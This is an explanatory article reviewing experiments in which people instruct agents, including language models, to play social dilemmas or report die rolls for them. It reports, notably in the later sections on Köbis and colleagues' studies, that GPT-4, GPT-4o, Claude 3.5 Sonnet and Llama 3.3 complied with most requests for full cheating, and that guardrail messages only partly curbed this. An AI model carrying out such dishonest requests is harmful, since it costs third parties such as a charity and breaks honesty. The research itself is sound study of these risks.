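# Experiments on people instructing language-model assistants to play social dilemmas for them

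## What it means to have a language model play a social dilemma for you

A social dilemma is a game in which each player has a reason to act selfishly, whether hope of gain or fear, though all of them do better if all cooperate. Economists and psychologists have long used such games, with real money at stake, to measure how far people will cooperate. Researchers can now have participants write a few sentences telling a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how to play for them. The model's moves determine what the participant and the other players earn. Researchers want to know whether people ask for cooperation or for their own advantage, whether they ask for what they would have done themselves, and whether the model follows their instructions.

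Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran an experiment that shows how this kind of delegation works, although it used die rolls and had no second player, as a social dilemma would. Participants first read that each roll they reported would earn its value in cents, from 1 cent for a 1 to 6 cents for a 6. Those who passed a comprehension check watched short videos of a chatbot carrying out instructions of varying honesty. They then typed an instruction of at least eight characters on how to report ten die rolls. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was given the instruction and a description of the task, and it returned ten numbers. Those numbers could set the participant's bonus, which was at most 60 cents.

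An experiment on instructed play in a social dilemma replaces the die with a game in which somebody else's earnings also depend on the model's answer. The principal is the person the model plays for, who receives its earnings. The agent is the language model or program that makes the moves. The principal's text is the instruction, or prompt. In the comparison condition, called direct play, people make their own moves.

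So far, few researchers have run experiments in which people write instructions for a language model that then plays a social dilemma for them. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list it as an open question whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less inclined to cooperate. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related experiments, in which people programmed simpler agents or wrote instructions for bargaining, for choosing lotteries or for tasks that reward cheating.

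### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also uses for ten-round games between language models. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
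|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets only 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In a one-shot game, played only once, a player who cares only about their own points has no reason to cooperate. In a repeated game, the same partners play several rounds, so a player can respond to defection by defecting, and cooperating may earn even a selfish player more points. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 30 points, compared with 10 for mutual defection. Taking turns exploiting each other earns less than steady cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5 points per round.

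The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players starts with an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and divides it equally among everyone, contributors or not:

own payoff = endowment − own contribution + (r/n) × sum of all contributions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, used ten players, 10 tokens each and r = 3, so that a contributed token returned only 0.3 tokens to the person who gave it. With those numbers everyone ends the first round with 30 tokens if all give everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. One player who keeps all 10 while the other nine give theirs ends with 37, and leaves the nine with 27 each. (Their players were language models and scripted bots, and wealth carried over from round to round; in the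 standard game each round starts with a fresh endowment.)

In the trust game, the first player, the trustor, receives a sum of money and may send any part of it to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples what the trustor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?* (2024), which credits the game to Berg and colleagues in 1995, starts the trustor with $10. If the trustor sends all of it, the trustee receives $30. If the trustee then returns half, both have $15, and if the trustee returns nothing, the trustor has nothing. An instruction for this game has to fit the role, because trusting and repaying trust are different acts, and a principal may care about one more than the other.

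Four more games need only a sentence or so each.

- In the dictator game one player divides a sum, such as the $10 that Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave their participants, and the recipient has no move at all. Strictly this is no dilemma, since the total is fixed, but researchers often run it beside the others as a measure of plain generosity.
- The stag hunt is what the prisoner's dilemma becomes if defecting against a cooperator pays 2 and not 5: the best reply to cooperation is then cooperation, and the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will.
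- The snowdrift game comes from swapping the two lowest payoffs, so that a lone cooperator gets 1 and two defectors get 0: each player would like the other to do the work, but would rather do it alone than see it left undone.
- In the collective-risk game a group must pay a target sum into a common account or risk losing whatever its members have kept.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies a collective-risk game played in groups of four. Each member started with 40 coins, and the group had ten rounds to contribute a total of 80. If it fell short, members had a 50% chance of losing the coins they had left. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each has a 50% chance of keeping all 40, which also averages 20.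 A group that misses the target may therefore have failed to coordinate, or its members may have preferred the gamble, and the total contributed does not show which.

The same instruction can call for different moves in different games. "Earn me as much as you can" calls for defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and for keeping the whole $10 in the dictator game. In the stag hunt, the best move depends on what the assistant expects the partner to do. An advantage-seeking instruction, which puts the principal's own payoff first, at others' expense if needed, can therefore lead the assistant to cooperate. An instruction to cooperate conditionally, meaning if the others do or are expected to, can also lead to cooperation, so the two instructions may be impossible to tell apart from the moves alone.

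### Four ways to direct an agent

A principal can fix rules, choose training data, set a goal or write free text.

To fix an agent's rules, the principal enters its move for every situation it can meet. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers one round needs three entries: the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. Each entry has two options, so there are eight possible agents. One is tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Terrucha and colleagues gave their participants a larger form. Participants entered a contribution for each level that the other members could have averaged in the previous round. They then entered a second set of replies and the total in the common account at which the agent should switch from the first set to the second. Nobody could alter the agent during the game.

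With training data, the principal picks examples for the agent to imitate. Köbis and colleagues offered three datasets of die reports, one honest, one with occasional cheating and one in which every report was a 6. Each showed ten rolls but only five reports, so participants were somewhat unsure what they would get, like programmers, who seldom inspect a whole dataset. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used a similar method. They gave a language model 13 choices that the participant had already made and asked it to choose as that person would.

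A goal is even coarser. Köbis and colleagues gave participants a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and a simple program chose which die rolls to misreport. A comparable dial for the prisoner's dilemma could run from maximizing the principal's own points to maximizing the two players' combined points.

People can also give instructions in free text. In a programme described by the German research centre RC Trust (2026), Terrucha and Köbis offer all four methods in the dictator, prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and stag-hunt games, so the method can vary while the game stays the same.

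The method of instruction matters because it determines how much the principal has to spell out. Köbis and colleagues argue that explicit rules force a person to name the dishonest act, which is about as morally uncomfortable as committing it, while datasets, goals and free text allow a vague command whose details the machine fills in. Their cheating experiments test this idea, which should in principle also apply to social dilemmas. A principal who enters "defect" in all three boxes of a form can hardly deny having asked for defection, but it is debatable what one who writes "do what's best for me" has asked for.

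Unlike a form, free text also lets principals give reasons and set conditions of any complexity. A model told to "play fair, the other person probably needs the money as much as I do" can apply that reason to situations the principal never thought of, which a table of replies cannot do. A principal can also tell the model to cooperate until the partner defects twice, and to defect in the last round whatever has happened. An agent that remembers only one round could not follow that instruction. The model can check a condition like "cooperate if they cooperate" in a repeated game, but in a one-shot game with simultaneous moves it has to guess what the partner will do.

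The drawback is that people leave things out of their instructions. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out. In their experiment, the instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters. When the researchers had a language model describe the same people's preferences from their past choices, it produced 1,546 characters.

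The agent also reads what the experimenter adds to the principal's text: a description of the game, the payoffs and the agent's role, and in repeated games some record of earlier rounds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* holds a prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies only the format of the persona given to the model, the framing of the rules and the format of the model's memory. So an agent that departs from its principal's wishes may be responding to the experimenter's wording.

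### What people would do, what they ask for, and what the agent does

It is easy to confuse how often people would cooperate in direct play, how often they ask an agent to cooperate, and how often the agent actually cooperates. Comparing the last two shows the agent's fidelity, meaning how closely its moves match the instruction.

A researcher who compares only people's own choices with their agents' choices can miss changes that happen in between. Suppose 60 of 100 people would cooperate if they played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma themselves, but only 50 of the 100 write cooperative instructions when asked to instruct an agent. The agent cooperates in 45 (90%) of those 50 cases and in 15 (30%) of the other 50. That makes 60 in total, the same as if people had played themselves.

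People asked for less cooperation than they would have shown in direct play, but the agents' errors offset the difference. Of the hundred principals, 60 would have cooperated themselves and only 50 asked their agents to cooperate, yet 60 agents did. A researcher who compares only direct play with the agents' moves would therefore wrongly conclude that delegating changed nothing. Twenty principals got a move they had not asked for: 5 wanted cooperation and got defection, and 15 wanted defection and got cooperation. The error lowers the expected score of those 15, because if each agent meets another drawn at random from this population, a cooperating agent earns 1.8 points on average and a defecting one 3.4.

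The general form is short. If a share q of principals ask for cooperation, and the agent cooperates on a share h of those requests and on a share k of the rest, then

final cooperation rate = q × h + (1 − q) × k

Many combinations of q, h and k give the same rate, so we cannot infer any of them from the rate alone. Someone could also wrongly blame the principals for a change caused by the agent. Suppose 60 of 100 people ask for cooperation, exactly as many as would have cooperated themselves, and the agent cooperates on 70% of those requests and on 10% of the others. The cooperation rate falls from 60% to 46%, even though the principals want as much cooperation as before. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If people ask for less cooperation, one might change how they give instructions, but if the agent departs from good instructions, one has to change the model or the text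 around it.

Even when an agent follows its rules exactly, its behavior can fail to reveal what its principal asked for. In the experiment of Terrucha and colleagues, most agents appeared to contribute a nearly constant amount each round, but only 16 of the 284 people who programmed an agent had entered a truly fixed strategy. The rest had made their agent's contributions depend on what the others gave. These agents settled into a steady pattern because of the groups they landed in, and the same agent might have behaved quite differently in another group.

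When principals fill in a form, the researcher can read the request from the entries, but free text needs interpretation, and the result depends on who interprets it. Köbis and colleagues asked principals which number they had intended the agent to report for each roll, and had both human raters and GPT-4 classify the texts. The human raters found requests for cheating in a larger share of the texts than the principals admitted to. Either the raters were too suspicious or the principals understated how much cheating they had requested. A study of social dilemmas that classifies instructions as cooperative or selfish must also choose whose interpretation to trust.

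Ellis and Huang followed the chain person by person, using lotteries rather than a social dilemma. Participants wrote an instruction about how to choose between lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 (a model made by Anthropic) applied it to 13 new pairs, and the participants chose from the same pairs themselves. The agent's choices matched the person's own 71% of the time, compared with 65% for an agent with no information about the person. Descriptions that Claude wrote from each participant's earlier choices raised the match to 73%, so the way participants wrote their instructions explains part of the shortfall. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to each person's earlier choices, reached only 75%, so people's choices are probably hard to predict by any method. The instruction is therefore not the only reason an agent's choices differ from the person's own.

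### Why pay, comprehension checks and direct play matter

Without pay, an instruction to be generous costs its writer nothing, and most people like to appear generous. Pay gives them a reason to write what they want to happen. In a social dilemma, the other player must also be a person with real earnings, because otherwise nobody benefits from cooperation or is harmed by a selfish instruction.

Experimenters commonly pay for one randomly drawn part of the session, which gives participants reason to take every part seriously. Ellis and Huang drew one of four sets of choices, one made by the participant and three by agents with different information, and paid out a single lottery from that set. The sums are modest, though. Their participants earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5, for about 27 minutes, and people may not write instructions for such sums as carefully as they would negotiate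 a salary.

Comprehension checks guard against a different error. Someone who misreads the payoff table may cooperate, or ask for cooperation, by accident, and the researcher will mistake the confusion for goodwill. Such misunderstandings can be common. In a second task run by Köbis and colleagues, participants earned some income and told an agent how to report it for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The researchers recruited 993 people, removed 41 as probable bots, and then removed another 257 because their instructions made no sense, which left 695. Most of the 257 had misunderstood the task. Some told the agent to apply the tax itself, and others told it to change the tax rate. Removing such people is reasonable, but it leaves a sample of those who can write a usable instruction, and fidelity measured on them is likely to be higher than among the general public.

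Language models have created a new reason to exclude participants. Ellis and Huang dropped 23 people who had pasted text into the box where they were supposed to write, since the text might not have been their own. Another chatbot may well have written it, in which case the experiment would measure how one model instructs another.

The figure of 60 in the invented example comes from a direct-play condition, without which a researcher cannot say whether people ask for more or less cooperation than they would have shown themselves. Researchers can run this condition with different people or with the same people. Terrucha and colleagues had 284 people program agents and 176 others play for themselves. This design compares averages, so it cannot show which individuals changed. Köbis and colleagues had the same people report die rolls themselves and write instructions, which allows a comparison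 within each person, but people may try to be consistent with what they did a few minutes earlier. They randomized the order of the tasks so that this effect would not always favor the same task. Ellis and Huang had participants make their own choices after writing instructions, and did not tell them that those choices would be the benchmark, so that nobody would change a choice to fit an earlier instruction.

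Whether people have to delegate also matters. When delegation is optional, those who choose it are a self-selected group, so their instructions could differ from direct play because of who they are. Terrucha and Köbis therefore run three conditions: direct play, required delegation and a free choice between the two. Comparing the first two under random assignment isolates the effect of giving instructions, and the third shows who chooses to delegate.

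## The case that delegating makes people ask for more cooperation

Several researchers believe that people become more cooperative when they instruct an agent to play a repeated social dilemma for them, because they decide before play begins. People who play directly decide again in every round, often just after seeing another player withhold cooperation. In the researchers' main experiments, people chose agents from a short list or programmed them by filling in a form. None of these agents was a language model, so any conclusion about written instructions is an inference.

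A player in the collective-risk game may intend to pay a fair share but stop in round four when she sees that someone has paid nothing, because she is angry or afraid of being exploited. Or she may keep paying until round eight, then decide to keep her last coins and let the others pay the rest. Either lapse can make the group miss its target and cost her everything she has kept. If she had set up an agent beforehand, she would have made her plan calmly, and the agent would have kept paying regardless of how she felt in round four.

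Delegating might make people ask for more cooperation for two reasons. The first is commitment, since delegating holds people to a plan they might otherwise abandon. The second is emotional distance, since people who set a policy in advance aren't reacting to a fresh provocation or an immediate reward. Some researchers add that anyone who must write a rule for every possible case will look for a principle that covers them all, and fairness is an obvious candidate. The commitment is limited, though. It keeps people from acting on second thoughts, but it doesn't prove their good intentions to other players, who cannot read the agent's rules before play starts.

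### Choosing an agent from a list

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested the idea in Brussels, mostly on university students. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group's payments totaled less than 120 units, its members had a 90% chance of losing their remaining units.

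In one condition, 90 people each picked one of five agents to play for them. Three of the agents paid the same amount every round, either 0, 2 or 4. A "compensator" paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent paid only if they had paid 10 or more. (Five players pay 10 in total if each pays a fair share of 2.) All five agents stopped paying once the group reached its target. Participants saw the agents labelled with letters, so the names didn't suggest which were generous or greedy.

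Another 48 people customized an agent, choosing its opening payment, a threshold, and its payments when the others' total fell below, at or above that threshold. In a third condition, 48 people played directly in groups of three people and three agents. The researchers took those agents from customized groups that had succeeded, hoping the agents would lead the people to cooperate. For comparison, they used 72 people who had played directly in an earlier experiment.

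| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people, playing directly | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents picked from the list | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six customized agents | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The increase looks large but comes from few groups. In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this unusual would occur about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. The direct players also came from an earlier experiment, so the two sets of people may have differed in other ways.

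The choice of agents is more direct evidence of what people asked for. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared the choices with the predictions of a model based on the earlier direct play. People picked the agent that always paid 4 and the reciprocal agent more often than predicted, and fewer people than predicted picked the agent that never paid. In an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), most participants said that they had wanted the group's success more than their own benefit. Both findings support the view that delegating makes people ask for more cooperation, but people may describe their motives generously, and the model's predictions may not match what these people would have done themselves.

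The customized agents look less generous. About 31% always paid 2, and only 8% never paid. The largest share, 41%, compensated, paying more when the others paid less. That helps the group, but the researchers regard compensating as mostly selfish when people do it, because the player lets others go first and pays no more than necessary. The high risk also gave selfish people a reason to cooperate. Each member keeps 20 units if everyone pays a fair share, but can expect only 4 if nobody pays. Success therefore depends a good deal on coordination, and a principal could want the group to succeed without caring about anyone else in it.

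Delegation also had drawbacks. Earnings varied more in all three conditions with agents than in direct play, so some members bore more of the burden. Most principals said afterwards they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customized their agent were more likely to say they would delegate again. If delegation had been optional, many of the people whose agents cooperated might not have used one.

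The mixed groups did hardly any better than groups made up only of people. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the participants thought that the people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more. Playing alongside cooperative agents apparently does not have the same effect as delegating to one.

### Aiming at the target and missing it

The follow-up, by Terrucha and colleagues, used a four-person game with a target of 80 coins and a lower risk of 50%. The researchers independently varied whether people programmed agents or played directly, and whether each round allowed payments of 0, 2 or 4 coins or any whole number from 0 to 4. They then gave the 115 groups an unannounced second game, for which principals could reprogram their agents after seeing how the other members had programmed theirs.

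With three payment levels, groups of agents contributed an average of 91.78 coins in the first game and 79.85 in the second, significantly more than groups of direct players in both games. With five levels, contributions did not differ significantly. Agents paid something in more rounds with either set of levels, but their groups did not reach the target more often. With three levels, success rates did not differ significantly. With five, 91% of direct-play groups reached the target in each game, compared with roughly half of the groups that delegated.

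Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures of the delegating groups largely to imprecision, and an invented example shows how a small imprecision can be enough. Suppose the permitted payments are 0, 2 and 4, and all four principals tell their agents to pay 2 whenever the others averaged 2. If every agent paid 2 each round, the group would collect 8 coins a round, or exactly 80 in ten rounds. Three of the agents open with 2, but the fourth principal, who wants to see what the others do first, has set an opening payment of 0.

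The first round then brings in 6 coins. For each of the three agents that paid, the other members' average contribution is 1.33, which the rules round to 2, so all four agents pay 2 from then on. The remaining nine rounds bring in 8 coins each, for a total of 78.

Everyone in this group wanted to reach the target, and nobody programmed an agent to exploit the others. The members have 82 coins left together, but with a 50% chance of losing them, they would keep only 41 on average. In direct play they would have seen 70 coins in the account before the last round, and any one of them could have paid 4 instead of 2 to reach the target.

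A careful principal could have programmed the agent to start paying 4 once the account held 70 coins. But if all four principals had done that in a group where every agent started by paying 2 a round, the account would have held 72 coins after nine rounds, all four agents would then have paid 4, and the group would have finished with 88, wasting 8. The principal has to choose a rule without knowing whether the agent will join a group that needs the extra coins or one that would overpay.

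The second game gave principals a chance to correct such errors. Those whose groups had failed raised their contributions compared with those whose groups had succeeded. Direct-play groups instead contributed less after a failure than after a success. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that direct players held a grudge while principals stayed focused on the target.

The difference also has more ordinary explanations. Groups that overshot the target had a reason to pay less next time, and groups that undershot it had a reason to pay more. Principals had also seen each other's programs, so they could tell when a low contributor had meant well, whereas direct players saw only the payments. Only 7 of the 44 direct-play groups failed the first game, so any conclusion about grudges rests on few groups.

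### Programming fair offers and cooperative cars

Other evidence for the view comes from two-player bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a sum between themselves and a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the division. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps their share even after a rejection, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer anything.

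In *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), 197 online participants played these games as proposers. Each divided 20 lottery tickets, either directly or by programming an agent with an offer. The researchers also varied whether participants believed the responder was a person or another person's agent, though a script gave all the responses. People offered 7.22 tickets on average through an agent and 6.39 when they played directly, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

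Participants also offered 0.93 fewer tickets to an agent than to a person (6.34 compared with 7.27). That drop is slightly larger than the 0.83 tickets that acting through an agent added to offers. If the two effects add up, they would roughly cancel once everybody delegates, and the net increase in offers would be largest while agents are still rare.

In a second experiment, 198 people were responders in an ultimatum game, with offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. People who played directly accepted 62% of these offers. Those who programmed an agent had to specify a reply to every possible offer, and their agents accepted only 39%. de Melo and colleagues interpret this as greater concern for fairness, and they may well be right, but every rejection also leaves both players with nothing. In their negotiation experiment, people acting through agents were also less willing to concede to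 a tough opponent or to reach an agreement. These results should worry anyone who hopes agents will make people easier to deal with.

They also fit poorly with the emotional-distance explanation. If programming an agent shields people from provocation, it should make insulting offers easier to accept. The results fit better with the idea that people who must decide every case in advance settle on a standard, such as refusing anything far from an even split, and apply it throughout. That standard would make proposers more generous and responders less willing to accept low offers.

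The same three researchers studied a social dilemma about driving in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019). Participants decided whether to turn off a car's air conditioning, which made the ride more comfortable but harmed the environment. They were more likely to turn it off when they programmed an autonomous car than when they drove, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* The researchers favor the explanation that programming makes short-term rewards less salient, so people give more weight to broader goals.

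The series had 1,225 participants, far more than the Brussels study. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect more selfishness. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma, without cars, so people's feelings about driving or the environment cannot be the whole explanation.

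### How much of the effect needs an agent?

Economists have long used the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. This resembles programming an agent, but without the agent. In a third experiment, de Melo and colleagues compared the two and found that deciding in advance increased concern for fairness just as programming did. So at least in these bargaining games, much of the apparent effect of delegation seems to come from when and how people decide.

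Even that may not carry over to the games that matter most here. In a footnote, de Melo and colleagues say that Brandts and Charness found no difference between the strategy method and direct interaction in the prisoner's dilemma or the chicken game (also called the snowdrift game). They also review negotiation experiments in which people made more demands through a representative than in person. Planning ahead can help people apply a norm of fairness, but it can also help them work out how to earn more.

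Binding commitment looks less important than the view suggests. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes a driving experiment in which programming still increased cooperation when people could reprogram their cars during the interaction. Being unable to change the plan therefore cannot be the whole cause of the increase. It could still matter in longer games, where temptation and resentment have time to build up.

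Handing over control without making a plan may instead reduce cooperation. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) had online drivers steer small robotic cars by remote control and found that automatic safety systems could break down norms of reciprocity between drivers. Those drivers could leave the coordination to the machine, whereas people who programmed agents in the other experiments had to think it through first. This may explain the different results, and it suggests that thinking ahead affects cooperation more than using a machine does.

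The short menu of agents is a more serious objection. Four of the five agents in the Brussels experiment contributed at least some of the time, so a participant who picked one at random would probably have got one that contributed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues argue that the options cannot explain the result, because groups did equally well with customized agents, which people could configure in about 800 ways. But customized agents still paid only 0, 2 or 4 each round. When Terrucha and colleagues later allowed payments of 1 and 3 as well, delegating no longer led to higher contributions.

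Much of that change happened in direct play. With only three levels, a player who wants to give less than the fair 2 in a round has to give nothing, and Terrucha and colleagues suspect that a visible zero angers the rest of the group more than a payment of 1 would. This supports the claim that provocation damages cooperation in direct play, but it also means letting people make smaller concessions can work better than giving them agents.

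People who write instructions in free text no longer choose from a menu. The advantage of deciding early is the part of the effect most likely to remain, because a person who writes an instruction before the game has nobody to be angry with yet. The part least likely to remain depends on having to fill in every reply, which people can avoid by writing a vague instruction. If working through the cases makes people fairer, a form may produce more cooperative requests than a chat window.

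A language model might be more precise. No combination of entries in the form could fully express the instruction "Get us to 80 coins, and don't pay more than you need to." A model that reads the account before every round could follow that instruction by adding the missing two coins at the end of the invented game, if it does the arithmetic correctly and the other agents don't all add them at once.

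There is little evidence on whether the cooperative effect extends beyond these simpler agents, apart from an increase in dictator-game giving in Terrucha and Köbis's research programme. The paper by Han and colleagues leaves the direction of the effect open. Its co-authors include Lenaerts, who worked on both collective-risk experiments, and Rahwan, whose experiments on cheating point in the opposite direction.

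## The case that delegating invites selfish requests and machines carry them out

People often pass up easy money to avoid the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest or looking dishonest to others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues argue that delegating to a machine weakens this restraint in two ways. The principal can profit from a lie without having to spell it out, and the machine lacks the discomfort that might lead a human assistant to refuse to tell it.

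Either half of the argument could be right without the other. If people feel as bad about asking for a lie as about telling one, delegating will not change what they ask for, but a compliant machine would still tell more of the lies they ask for than a reluctant person would. The researchers therefore measured requests and compliance separately.

### Rules, example data and a dial

In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report ten die rolls themselves or to delegate the reports by entering rules, choosing example data or setting the dial between accuracy and profit. Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, except that those in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated with each method, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. For study 2, the three delegation rows below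 count only people who chose to delegate.

| Method | People, study 1 | People, study 2 | Honest, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Entered rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Chose example data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Set the dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Over 84% of the people who used the dial asked for some dishonesty. Between a third and a half of those asked for as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. They stood to gain at most 25 cents by cheating. All participants saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60.

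The order of the methods fits the theory, since people cheated more with methods that required them to say less about how to cheat. Köbis and colleagues had expected rules to produce about as much honesty as direct reporting, because someone who enters "report a 6 when I roll a 1" has stated the lie explicitly. Instead, honesty fell by 20 percentage points. This result also fits poorly with the view that deciding in advance makes people behave better. The proposers in de Melo's bargaining experiments became more generous when they settled every case beforehand, but principals who did the same by filling in six rules became less honest.

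The 15% figure for the dial needs some care because the researchers counted a principal as honest only at the extreme setting, "maximize accuracy". Even one notch toward profit counted as partial cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would land on the honest setting one time in seven, or 14%, almost exactly the share observed. Random settings can't explain the whole result, because they would also produce full cheating only 14% of the time, and the actual share was about twice that or more. The main findings also held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of the categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

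Another possible explanation for the ranking is that a dial setting called "maximize profit" suggests to participants that they are allowed to maximize profit. They might then choose it with a clear conscience because they don't think of it as cheating. Measures of guilt and responsibility could separate this explanation from the moral-cost one, but Köbis and colleagues report that the answers to their many questions about moral emotions had no clear interpretation. The evidence for a lower moral cost is therefore the pattern of choices, and nobody has measured the cost directly.

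In a supplementary study, principals chose agents after seeing the agents' past die reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. By contrast, people who chose agents from a list in the Brussels collective-risk experiment favored those that contributed. The incentives probably explain much of the difference, because an agent that contributed too little in Brussels could cost its principal nearly everything, while a dishonest agent in the die-roll task could only increase its principal's earnings.

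### What people wrote

Study 3 switched to free-text instructions. Each of 390 participants wrote one instruction for a chatbot and another for a human agent, and also reported ten rolls themselves. The researchers drew one of the three tasks to determine the bonus. They measured how much cheating participants had asked for by the participants' stated intentions, by ratings from 98 people, and by ratings from GPT-4. The human raters and GPT-4 were not told which kind of agent each instruction was meant for.

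The principals reported that 25% of their instructions asked for cheating. GPT-4 classified 26% this way, and the human raters classified 40%. Most of the disagreement was over partial cheating, which the raters identified in 25% of the instructions, the principals in 10%, and GPT-4 in 8%.

By two of the three counts, people asked for about as much cheating in free text as with rules, and by all three they asked for far less than with the dial. This is a problem for the theory, which treats free text as one of the methods that let people be vague. People may have asked for more cheating with the dial because it supplies the words "maximize profit", while in free text they have to write the dishonest request themselves. If so, the format matters more than whether the agent is a language model, and an app with a ready-made "get me the best deal" button might bring out more selfish requests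 than a chat window.

The researchers had also predicted that people would ask for more dishonesty from machines than from other people, but they found no good evidence of this. The difference in the principals' stated intentions was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and neither the human raters nor GPT-4 detected a difference in the texts.

### What the agents did

Another 975 people served as human agents. Each carried out four instructions, one of which was drawn at random for payment. For that instruction, the agent could earn 5 cents for every roll reported as the principal had intended. An agent who refused to cheat could therefore lose up to 50 cents, a large sum for this experiment.

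Human agents and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. But when principals asked for full cheating, as in one instruction that ended "please cheat for the maximum", GPT-4 complied with 93% of the requests and people with 42%. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, so it did not arise simply because principals wrote instructions for machines that were easier to obey.

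Some human agents may have been honest only because they skimmed the instruction and copied down the rolls, which looks the same as refusing on principle. But inattention would have to be very common to explain the whole gap of 51 percentage points.

Suppose 15 of 100 principals ask for full cheating, about the share who said they did. At those rates of compliance, human agents would cheat fully for 6 of them and GPT-4 for 14, so full cheating would more than double with the same requests.

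Köbis and colleagues then gave 55 of the requests for full cheating to four models, accessed in January 2025. GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

The researchers also tested guardrails, which were short messages against cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. Another told the model that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, and the strictest told it that it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt (standing text from the operator that users don't see) or at the end of the principal's instruction.

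All six combinations reduced GPT-4's compliance to a minority of cases. The three newer models still cheated in most cases under every combination except the strict prohibition at the end of the principal's text. Across the four models, that prohibition cut the odds of compliance to 0.008 of what they had been. A model that had complied 98% of the time would still comply roughly 28% of the time, so even the best guardrail left a good deal of cheating.

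It is also the least practical, because no principal who wants a lie will add a sentence forbidding it. The operator would have to add the sentence, and would need to know in advance which kind of lie to forbid for each task. A general message in the system prompt would be much easier to use at scale, but it did little to stop the newer models. Köbis and colleagues suspect that developers had optimized these models more strongly to please users, but they did not test this.

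### When the tax goes to charity

Only the experimenter loses money in the die-roll task. In study 4, the tax task, 35% of the income participants declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $2 and declared all of it would keep $1.30 and send 70 cents to the charity, while someone who declared nothing would keep all $2. Participants strongly supported the Red Cross, rating it 5.7 out of 7 on average, so they had some reason to care about the loss.

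The 695 principals again wrote instructions for both kinds of agent. This time they intended machines to cheat slightly more, wanting human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines 82.9%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and again neither the human raters nor GPT-4 could detect it in the instructions. An agent receives only the text, so an intention that readers can't detect may not affect what the agent does.

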